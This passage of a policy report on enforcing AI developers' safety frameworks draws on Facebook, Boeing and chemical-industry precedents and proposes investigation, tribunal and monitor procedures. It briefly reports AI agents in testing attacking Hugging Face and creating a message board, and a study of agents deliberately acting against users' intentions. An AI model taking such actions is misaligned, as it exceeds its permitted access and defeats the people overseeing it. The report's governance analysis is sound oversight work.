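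According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a company that cooperates and fixes the problem, but reports it too late for the report to count as voluntary, will normally receive a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no monitor and a 50–75% cut in the penalty. In other cases prosecutors have more discretion. Cooperating companies must provide rolling updates and say where their facts came from, according to the National Law Review. The policy also gives credit for some reports that went to another regulator first. A similar rule would suit AI developers, who would often report to a state office first.

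Prosecutors also judge the company's compliance programme, its internal system for preventing and detecting violations. Under the department's guidance, they consider whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. A safety framework could look excellent in design but fail in practice.

An AI regulator could copy the discount for disclosure, but the penalties it would reduce are small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so a 75% cut would save a company at most $750,000, while a company that hid a violation and escaped detection could save the full $1 million. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its weapons classifiers without any such reward. A less scrupulous developer would probably disclose only if it faced a much larger penalty for concealment.

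### Facebook and the $5 billion fine

In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted a consent order. The order barred it from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. The FTC did not fine Facebook at this stage.

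The order nevertheless changed Facebook's position a good deal. Until then, Facebook had made its privacy promises on its own website, where it could edit them. The order imposed duties that it could not remove that way, and it could face heavy penalties for breaking them.

The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had broken the order within months. Facebook's main privacy page had warned users that information they shared with friends could also reach the apps those friends used. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the warning but kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop, but the FTC alleges that some developers still received this data until at least June 2018. Facebook also allegedly based how it enforced its rules against app developers on how much money it made from them.

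The FTC opened an investigation in 2018 and announced a settlement in July 2019, nearly seven years after the original order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved the deal three to two. Both dissenters thought it would not fix the underlying problems or deter Facebook enough.

The settlement came with a new 20-year order. An independent committee of the board now oversees privacy, and only that committee can remove the compliance officers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and faces personal civil and criminal penalties for false certification. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launching it. An outside assessor tests the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what management says.

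The assessor's first assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021. According to the FTC, it identified gaps and weaknesses that together presented substantial risks to the public, though the public version leaves out how many. In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Among other things, Meta (Facebook's new name) would not be able to release any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps.

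Meta calls the allegations meritless and says it has spent more than $5.5 billion on privacy since 2019 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Rejects Meta's Bid To Halt FTC Hearing Over Teens' Data*). It also argues that the FTC is acting as both prosecutor and judge (Insurance Journal, *Meta Loses Second Bid to Thwart FTC’s Change to Privacy Pact*, 2024). In March 2024, an appeals court refused to pause the proceeding. Another panel later held that the judge who had approved the $5 billion settlement still had authority over it, and sent Meta's objections back to him (MediaPost, *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). In April 2026, almost three years after the FTC proposed the release condition, the two sides were still arguing about whether the agency could reopen the order (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

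Asking a court to enforce its own order can be much faster. In December 2025 the FTC accused Cliq, a payment processor formerly called Cardflex, of violating a 2015 federal court order. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records that the court held the company in contempt five months later and imposed $6.5 million in compensation. The comparison with Meta is rough because Cliq is a much smaller company. But Meta's privacy duties were in an FTC order rather than a court order, and much of the delay has come from arguments over who has the power to change it.

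### Boeing and the broken agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, part of the flight-control system. The deception affected how much training the FAA required for pilots.

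Boeing admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which lasted three years. It agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. With compensation included, Boeing's total bill was about ten times the penalty.

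Prosecutors decided Boeing did not need a monitor. They believed the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Boeing would instead report to them on its compliance programme at least every three months.

The agreement gave prosecutors "sole discretion" to decide whether Boeing had broken it. Boeing would have 30 days to respond in writing but no right to a hearing on the point.

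In January 2024, days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. That May, prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the agreement by not properly extending its compliance programme to its factories. They did not have to prove a new fraud, because Boeing had also promised to build an effective programme.

An attachment to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out the prosecutors' reasoning and shows how they judge whether a compliance programme works. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own assessments identified a danger in doing assembly steps out of order, but senior executives gave priority to moving aircraft through the factory, and Boeing did too little to reduce the practice. The compliance department took no part in the assessments, so it never considered whether Boeing might be giving the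 FAA false records as a result. A regulator could similarly ask OpenAI who saw the alerts of 27 June and 5 July 2026, what the company changed, and whether anyone outside the testing team had a say.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He was concerned that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor (OPB, 2025). He also objected that Boeing would have had a veto over the choice.

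The next deal, a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, was more lenient. Boeing no longer had to plead guilty, and it could choose its own "independent compliance consultant" in place of a monitor. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. Prosecutors argued that the agreement secured the maximum fine, that Boeing had made meaningful progress, and that a trial was risky. Some families supported the agreement and others opposed it.

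Judge O'Connor wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety. He called the risk of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing had already confessed. He still dismissed the charge, since a judge may not refuse merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest. The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the law on victims' rights gave the appeals court no power to review whether the dismissal was wise. That ruling took effect in June 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

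The prosecutors' discretion let them find a breach within months and without a trial, far faster than the FTC has managed with Meta. But it also let them respond to a broken agreement with another agreement, on easier terms than the plea deal, and nobody else could stop them. An AI developer's settlement would have the same weakness if only the official who negotiated it could enforce it.

### Whether companies reoffend

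In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the Deputy Attorney General, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This counts only the offences that prosecutors discovered and pursued. But a company with over 100,000 employees will have some offenders however good its controls are. Boeing's record before 2021 included a conviction in 1989 over military planning documents, a non-prosecution agreement in 2006 over procurement fraud, and a civil settlement with the FAA in 2015 over safety and quality. Of these, only the FAA settlement has much to do with the 737 MAX.

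It is hard to say whether settlements reduce reoffending. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements worked, and recommended that it develop some. Monitors are particularly difficult to evaluate because prosecutors tend to impose them on companies with the worst controls. Those companies might reoffend more often than others even if monitors greatly reduced their reoffending. No study seems to have convincingly separated the effect of monitors from the effect of weak controls.

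Environmental law offers better evidence on self-reporting. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied American industrial facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations to regulators and committed to policing themselves. These facilities later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from them, and the results suggest this trust was mostly deserved.

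An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to carry out their commitments to police themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. A disclosure discount may therefore work well for a developer that already takes its framework seriously but badly for the one regulators worry about most.

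### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to today's AI safety frameworks. The industry's American trade association created it after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In its early years, the programme had no independent checks and no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

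Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's register of toxic releases to compare members' plants with non-members' between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for the chemicals' toxicity and for how much a plant of that size and type would normally release. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspected opportunism, since a dirty company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little else.

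Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later used a different method to study 1,867 plants belonging to 980 companies from 1988 to 2001. They reached an even less favorable result, estimating that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

Neither study was an experiment, and companies that joined may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. AI frameworks are also more public than the chemical codes were, so watchdogs can at least compare promises with system cards. But the Seoul commitments of 2024, like early Responsible Care, had no inspector or penalty, and many signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

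### Paid lawyers, privilege and secret reports

The company under suspicion chooses and pays the law firm that investigates it, so a firm that wants more work has a reason to define the problem narrowly and blame a few junior people. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that prosecutors will distrust a firm caught protecting its client, and that a company gets no credit for cooperating if it hides the facts. That argument is reasonable when prosecutors can check the work, but it is weaker for an AI developer because few officials could tell whether the lawyers had asked for the right test logs.

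Legal privilege may also keep the best account of what happened in the lawyers' files. Communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice are confidential, and the lawyers' interview notes often are too. Companies argue that without this protection they would never commission an honest investigation. However, privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a settlement can limit its effects. Boeing's 2021 agreement required it to list anything it withheld and prove that each claim of privilege was valid. The rejected plea deal went further by ruling out attorney-client privilege between Boeing and its monitor, as Manufacturing Dive reported.

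The public may not see the monitor's findings either. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after failing to prevent money laundering. When a customer asked to read one of the monitor's reports, the trial judge ordered the release of a redacted version, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. Confidentiality may help staff speak more freely to a monitor, and a published report on an AI developer could reveal how to defeat its safeguards. A public summary of each breach and its repair would balance disclosure and confidentiality fairly well. Illinois is set to require something similar for its yearly audits.

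Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, even if they knew nothing about the offence. One Boeing employee, a technical pilot, went on trial over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him. Defenders of corporate fines point out that shareholders also profit from the savings an offence brings, and that losses give them a reason to replace the managers. If founders and employees own much of an AI developer, a fine would reach some of the people responsible. Personal certifications like those Zuckerberg signs are a more direct way to reach them.

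### Terms that could fit an AI developer

The table lists terms a state could seek from a developer that has broken its safety framework. California could ask for several of them if it settles with OpenAI.

| Term | Precedent | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties | Facebook's 2012 order | The company cannot loosen the clause it broke until the settlement ends |
| Release condition | The FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta | No new frontier model until a monitor confirms in writing that the required safeguards are running |
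| Independent testing | Facebook's 2019 settlement | The monitor examines logs and tests safeguards directly |
| Personal certification | Facebook's 2019 settlement | The chief executive and the officer who approves releases certify compliance every quarter |
| No privilege against the monitor | Boeing's rejected plea deal | The company cannot use its lawyers to keep test results or incident reports from the monitor |
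| A judge decides on breach | The Cliq contempt case | The state, the monitor or the company can take a disputed breach to court |

A developer can normally escape a demanding clause in its safety policy by rewriting it, as xAI did with its dishonesty limit. Few routes other than a settlement can address this problem. If a court-approved settlement fixed the policy's text, the developer would have to ask the court before changing it.

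The release condition would probably be the most powerful term, because even a short delay to an important model could cost a leading developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine. The condition would have to cover internal use as well as public launches. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's own use of the model, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

Such a condition could also do harm, because a monitor who fears blame might refuse to approve anything, and a less careful competitor would gain from the delay. The settlement should therefore limit the monitor's review to the safeguards at issue, require each decision within days, and let the company install urgent security fixes without waiting. The FTC's proposal for Meta was much broader. It would have blocked every new or modified product if the privacy programme had any material gap.

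The state should choose the monitor, after checking for financial ties to the developer and its rivals. Judge O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea deal partly because it gave the company a veto over its monitor, and he was more worried when Boeing was later allowed to choose its own consultant.

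## A workable procedure from complaint to sanction

A settlement comes late, when the authorities have already gathered evidence and the company has decided not to fight. Before that, someone has to take the complaint, secure the records and decide whether the company broke its safety framework. No single route does all of this well. A workable procedure would split these tasks among the company, outside evaluators, a regulator and a tribunal, with deadlines short enough for the result to matter.

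Most of this procedure would need a statute. The regulator could be New York's new supervisory office, a similar office in California, or a federal agency. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal agency after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency*, it would work like the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony. It would open a case only on a clear trigger, limit its investigation to the incident, and take priority over other agencies so that a company did not face several inquiries at once.

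Some breaches, such as xAI's apparent one, cause no incident, so the agency would also need to investigate credible allegations that a developer has broken a particular clause of its safety policy.

### Taking the complaint

A regulator should accept complaints directly from staff, contractors, rivals and the public, much as Sweden's research misconduct board does. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and a channel for citizens to report AI incidents.

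Under SB 53, the state mostly has to wait for a breach to surface. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The duty to report incidents does not solve this problem because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, it may not have covered even the Hugging Face attack.

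A body that accepts complaints from anyone will receive a lot of them. According to The Decoder, METR's study of four leading developers in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and few of those would involve a broken clause of a developer's safety policy. A complaint form should ask for the clause, the date and the evidence, but if an engineer knows only that something is wrong, staff should find the clause themselves.

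### Freezing the records

The regulator should order the company to preserve its records within a day of receiving a credible complaint, and before telling the company who made it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence first, even if other evidence would prove more. A model's internal activations and the exact text it was working from may exist only while the model runs. Investigators can collect its weights and training data later, as long as someone takes a digital fingerprint of them at the start so nobody can swap them unnoticed.

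Most complaints will arrive after the short-lived evidence is gone, so the law should also require routine record-keeping. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. For a dispute over a framework, the records should also include release approvals, safeguard settings and the messages in which staff discussed what a clause meant.

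Evaluators already embedded at the company would be best placed to copy the records, followed by an internal auditor. The regulator can receive cryptographic fingerprints of the model weights while the weights stay at the company. The main drawbacks are the storage required and some intrusion into employees' messages, which seem small compared with losing the evidence.

### Sorting complaints

Within a week, the regulator's staff should assess whether the allegation, if true, would breach the policy in force at the time under any reasonable reading, and whether serious harm could occur before a decision. A missed deadline can be decided quickly from the documents alone. A missing safeguard needs a technical investigation. A dispute about wording should go to the tribunal early, because its ruling may make months of testing unnecessary.

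With only a week to screen complaints, staff will sometimes discard a good one. They should give written reasons for closing a complaint, and the complainant should be able to ask a second official to review the decision. The regulator is better placed than the company to screen complaints, but it will need at least one technical adviser on call.

### How sure the decision-maker should be

A decision-maker can miss a real breach, at a cost *M*, or find a breach that did not happen, at a cost *F*. If *p* is the probability of a breach, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM* and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is better when

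> *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a breach is as bad as wrongly finding one, the threshold of proof is 50%, the preponderance standard. If missing a breach is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. That may suit a short pause, which costs a company some revenue but could prevent serious harm. If a false finding is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%, which may suit a decision that ends someone's career.

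A single case could therefore use several standards of proof. If the evidence made a breach 60% likely, the tribunal could restrict the model and find against the company, but it could not bar the officer who certified the release.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Correct decisions cost nothing.** In reality, even a justified pause costs money. If a pause costs the company the same amount whether or not there was a breach, the 20% threshold becomes 25%.
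- **Someone can compare the costs.** The public mostly bears *M*, while the company or its officer bears *F*.
- **The probability means something.** When tests are inconclusive, experts may disagree so widely that a figure of 20% is little more than a guess.
- **The choice is between acting now and never acting.** If decisive evidence will arrive in two days, waiting may be better than either.
- **Companies do not change their behaviour.** A low threshold for fines might push developers to write vaguer frameworks.

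*M* should include only the harm a missed breach can be expected to cause, so the possibility of a catastrophe does not always make *M* greater than *F*, and not every suspicion justifies a pause. If a breach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $1 billion disaster while the case is open, that risk adds $100,000 to *M*. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but a regulator that asks for a pause should have to give its reasoning.

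### Restrictions while a case is open

A company can pause a model voluntarily, a regulator can order it to, or a judge can issue an injunction. The Trump administration improvised a fourth method in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Lawfare senior editor Alan Rozenshtein called these controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems.

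Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a more formal power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let federal officials intervene in an emergency and require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

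When a developer is accused of a breach, the regulator should probably apply to a judge on the tribunal, who would hear both sides within three days. An order should last no more than two weeks unless the judge renews it. Like most British interim orders against doctors, it should impose conditions, such as real-time monitoring, rather than a ban.

Some orders will hold back harmless models while competitors continue. Companies may also hesitate to report their own lapses if a report automatically triggers a restriction. UVA Darden quotes a warning that rules which discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed. A judge should therefore consider whether the company reported the problem and has already contained it.

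### Finding the facts

The investigators need technical skill, legal power and independence from the company. In the OpenAI case, METR had the skill, but OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists questions that remained open afterwards, including why OpenAI did not shut down the test after discovering that its agents had created a message board. Members of Congress were independent of OpenAI, but they demanded key records from it "to little avail", as Mission Local reported.

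The regulator could hire its own technical staff, but it would struggle to match the salaries at AI companies. It would be more practical to appoint outside specialists and lend them the regulator's powers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) finds that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest and gives the state access to a wider range of skills. Public appointment also adds bureaucracy, and private auditors may get less access than officials would. A standing list of approved investigators would reduce the resulting delay, and an official who accompanied them could deal with refusals of access.

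The European Union has some of these pieces. Its national authorities can inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, obtain source code, and the AI Office has similar powers over providers of the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The EU also has a scientific panel of independent experts, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel can only raise concerns. Its members cannot compel access and conduct evaluations only if the Commission appoints them.

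The investigators should choose their own questions and publish a short factual account within two weeks if they can. A case about documents and settings should take about a month. A full investigation of a model's behaviour may take longer, and a tribunal should not rush one to meet a deadline. The company should have a few days to correct errors. The investigators' report should set out what happened and leave the tribunal to decide whether the company broke its policy.

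### Who pays the investigator

It seems fair for the accused company to pay, since taxpayers did not create the problem and the leading developers can afford it. But an investigator whom the company chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient that Illinois's auditors have.

Pollution audits in India provide unusually good evidence on this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The experiment covered 473 factories and put 233 under a new system, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee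 from a central fund, and knew that independent agencies might recheck their results. In the second year, these auditors also got a bonus for accuracy.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that auditors under the new system reported more accurately, and it finds similar conflicts of interest in financial audits and credit ratings. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. But the experiment is still strong evidence against letting an accused developer choose and pay its investigator.

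Public funding is the obvious alternative, but a legislature can cut it. The NTSB, a federal agency, spends the vast majority of its budget on staff, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. Federal research-misconduct findings fell as the office responsible lost staff. Fines would not be enough to fund investigations either. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits alone, or 40% of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

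A levy on all large developers, in proportion to revenue, seems the best compromise for funding investigations. New York already plans to fund its office through fees. The regulator would hold the money, assign the investigators and pay them the same rate whatever they found. It would also buy their computing time so that they didn't need credits from the accused company. Careful companies would pay for inquiries into careless ones, which is unfair. Making a company that broke its framework reimburse the cost of the inquiry would reduce this unfairness, but the money should go to the state's general budget so that investigators gain nothing from finding a breach.

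### Separating the investigator from the judge

Regulators often investigate and decide cases themselves. This is cheaper and keeps expertise in one place, but people who have spent months building a case tend to believe in it. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally bars officials who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, though it exempts the heads of the agency. But in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about a Wisconsin medical board, the Supreme Court held that combining the two roles does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

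Pilots sanctioned by the FAA can appeal to the NTSB, a separate agency that also hears appeals against the FAA's civil penalties. AI cases would benefit from a similarly separate appeals body. Companies are likely to challenge any decision, and they could easily object to a regulator acting as both prosecutor and judge, as Meta has done with the FTC for years.

A panel made up of a judge, a technical expert and a member of the public could decide the case, with the judge as chair. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 11* bars public members of a special board of inquiry into an air accident from having a financial interest in an aviation business involved in the accident. An AI panel should exclude anyone with shares in the accused developer or its rivals, which will rule out many qualified people. The regulator could keep costs down by maintaining a list of part-time members, because few cases would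 need a full hearing.

### Who interprets an ambiguous clause

The tribunal, not the company, should decide what the framework means. It is harder to say what the tribunal should do when two readings are reasonable.

Under *contra proferentem*, a rule of contract law, courts interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. There is a good case for applying this rule to safety frameworks, because the developer chose the words, could have clarified them, and benefits from the ambiguity. A developer that expects to lose disputes over unclear text also has a reason to write clearly.

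Courts may read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but usually only after other methods of interpretation have failed. A safety framework differs from an ordinary contract because nobody bargained for its terms. If its ambiguities were read against the company, a company that had promised more than the law required might respond by promising less. Criminal law resolves ambiguities about penalties in favor of the accused, because people should be able to know in advance what will get them punished.

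When a clause is ambiguous, the tribunal should probably treat correction and punishment differently. It would first consider the clause, the rest of the framework and anything the company had published about it before the dispute. If two reasonable readings remained, it would adopt the one less favourable to the company and order it to comply. It would not fine the company or punish an officer if they had honestly relied on the other reading before the release.

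Companies could also ask the regulator for a ruling in advance, and the regulator would have to answer within five working days. A developer that noticed an ambiguity and released the model without asking would have a weaker claim to leniency.

If a clause leaves a decision to the company's judgement, as "sufficiently minimized" does, the tribunal should check who made the judgement, what evidence they had, and whether a reasonable person could have reached it. This would catch a company that never considered the question, but it would miss most companies that considered it and reached the wrong answer.

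### Penalties, secrets and appeals

The tribunal's usual remedy should be an order to fix the breach, with a deadline and an independent check. Fines should follow if the company was careless or dishonest, and large ones will probably need a court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud. A federal AI tribunal that fined companies for misleading the public might face the same objection. Going to court takes time, but the tribunal can order the company to fix the breach before a court decides on the fine.

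When the tribunal publishes its decision, developers will want to protect their secrets, and critics will suspect them of hiding embarrassing findings as well. Charnock and colleagues consider an exit clause that would let a developer disclose only that a voluntary assessment took place, not what it found. Such a clause would be unacceptable in a disciplinary case, though it might persuade a reluctant company to admit evaluators for a voluntary assessment.

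The two concerns are easier to reconcile if the tribunal protects the evidence and publishes the finding. Charnock and colleagues describe how experts in American patent cases read the other side's source code on secured computers, remove no copies, and log every inspection. Investigators could examine a developer's most sensitive material this way. The company could propose redactions, but the tribunal would decide on them and say whether each one affected the reasons for its conclusion. It would always publish the clause, the dates, the result and the penalty, though it could delay details of a security flaw until the company had fixed it.

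Protecting secrets will still leave some readers unable to check the reasoning. The tribunal should also publish decisions that clear a company, because an accused developer deserves a public answer and other developers can learn from how the tribunal interpreted the policy.

The company and the regulator should both be able to appeal to a court, as in British medical cases, and each would have 30 days to do so. A complainant could ask the regulator to appeal but could not appeal directly. This will disappoint some whistleblowers, but it prevents endless cases. The court should review points of law afresh and overturn factual findings only for serious error. Fines should not be due until the appeal is decided, but orders to restore a safeguard should stay in force unless the court suspends them.

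### GPT-5.3-Codex, stage by stage

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful test because the two sides disagree about both the rule and the facts. The Midas Project reads the rule as requiring safeguards against misalignment whenever a model with High cyber capability is used internally at large scale, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

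| Stage | Evidence needed | If large-scale use is enough | If autonomy is also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and preservation | The framework in force, the system card and its drafts, monitoring settings, messages about the clause | Freeze records of internal use and safeguards | Freeze the autonomy test results as well |
| Triage | The framework and the system card | The allegation describes a breach | It describes a breach only if the model had long-range autonomy |
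| Interim measures | How many staff and agents used the model, and how OpenAI monitored them | Restrict internal use or require stronger monitoring | Do the same only if there is enough evidence of autonomy |
| Fact-finding | Usage records, any Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group's records | Establish the scale of use and the quality of the safeguards | Establish the same facts and test the model's autonomy |
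| Decision | The investigators' report and both sides' arguments | Breach if use was large-scale and the safeguards fell short | No breach unless autonomy is also more likely than not |
| Sanction | When and why OpenAI adopted its reading | An order to comply, and a fine if OpenAI did not honestly rely on its reading before release | No penalty under this clause if the model lacked autonomy |
| Publication and appeal | Proposed redactions and the full record | Publish the interpretation; OpenAI could challenge it | Publish the autonomy finding with test details removed; the regulator could appeal |

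The judge hearing a request for interim measures would not yet know which reading was right, but could combine the possibilities. Let *r* be the probability that the Midas Project's reading is correct, *a* the probability that the model had long-range autonomy, and *s* the probability that OpenAI used the model on a large scale without adequate safeguards. If *s* does not depend on the other two, the probability of a breach is

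> *p* = *s* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*]

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 80%, *r* is 50% and *a* is 20%. The probability of a breach is then 48%, well above the 20% threshold for a short restriction but just below the 50% needed for a finding. Once the tribunal settles the meaning of the clause, the probability rises to 80% if it adopts the Midas Project's reading, or falls to 16% if it adopts OpenAI's. With these numbers, the interpretation would decide the case, and the tribunal might never need an expensive investigation of the model's autonomy.

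The drafting records would matter mainly for the penalty. If OpenAI's messages from 2025 showed that it had always meant to require both conditions, that would be evidence of good faith. The messages should count for less in deciding what the clause means, because the public could read only the published text. If the second condition first appeared in messages shortly before the launch, OpenAI would have a much weaker claim to leniency. The tribunal would have to decide separately whether the system card's opening claim about safeguards was misleading.

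If the Midas Project had complained on 10 February 2026, the day Nolan reported its allegation, triage could have ended by 17 February and an interim hearing been held by 20 February. With a month to establish the facts and two weeks to decide, the tribunal could have ruled by early April. The public record lacks the usage figures, monitoring records and internal messages the tribunal would have needed, so we cannot tell from it how the tribunal should have ruled.

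### The routes compared

The table describes the existing routes as they usually work. Individual cases vary a good deal, particularly in speed.

| Route | Speed | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Sanction | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Fast | Potentially complete | Low | Over the company's own staff | Delayed release, internal discipline | The company mostly decides |
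| Whistleblowing | Fast to raise an alarm, often slow to resolve | What the employee has seen | Varies; the employee risks their job | None | None directly | Depends on who receives the report |
| Investigators the company admits | Weeks, once both sides agree terms | Deep but negotiated | Moderate | None | Bad publicity | Detailed reports, with redactions |
| Professional discipline | Often years in medicine | Records of an individual's work | Fairly high, if colleagues do not dominate | Strong for medical boards, none for computing societies | Loss of a licence or membership | Usually public once charges or a hearing begin |
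| Regulators | Weeks to years | Company reports and official demands | High from the company, less so from politics | Strong in the EU, weaker in the American states | Fines; in the EU, also restrictions on a model | Limited until the regulator acts |
| Courts | Usually years, though urgent orders are faster | Broad, after disputes over evidence | Very high | Very strong | Injunctions, penalties and damages | Public rulings, some sealed evidence |
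| Settlements with a monitor | Months to negotiate, years to run | Broad, if the terms allow it | Depends on who chooses the monitor | Through the settlement and the threat of renewed action | Penalties, fixed duties and release conditions | Public terms, often secret reports |
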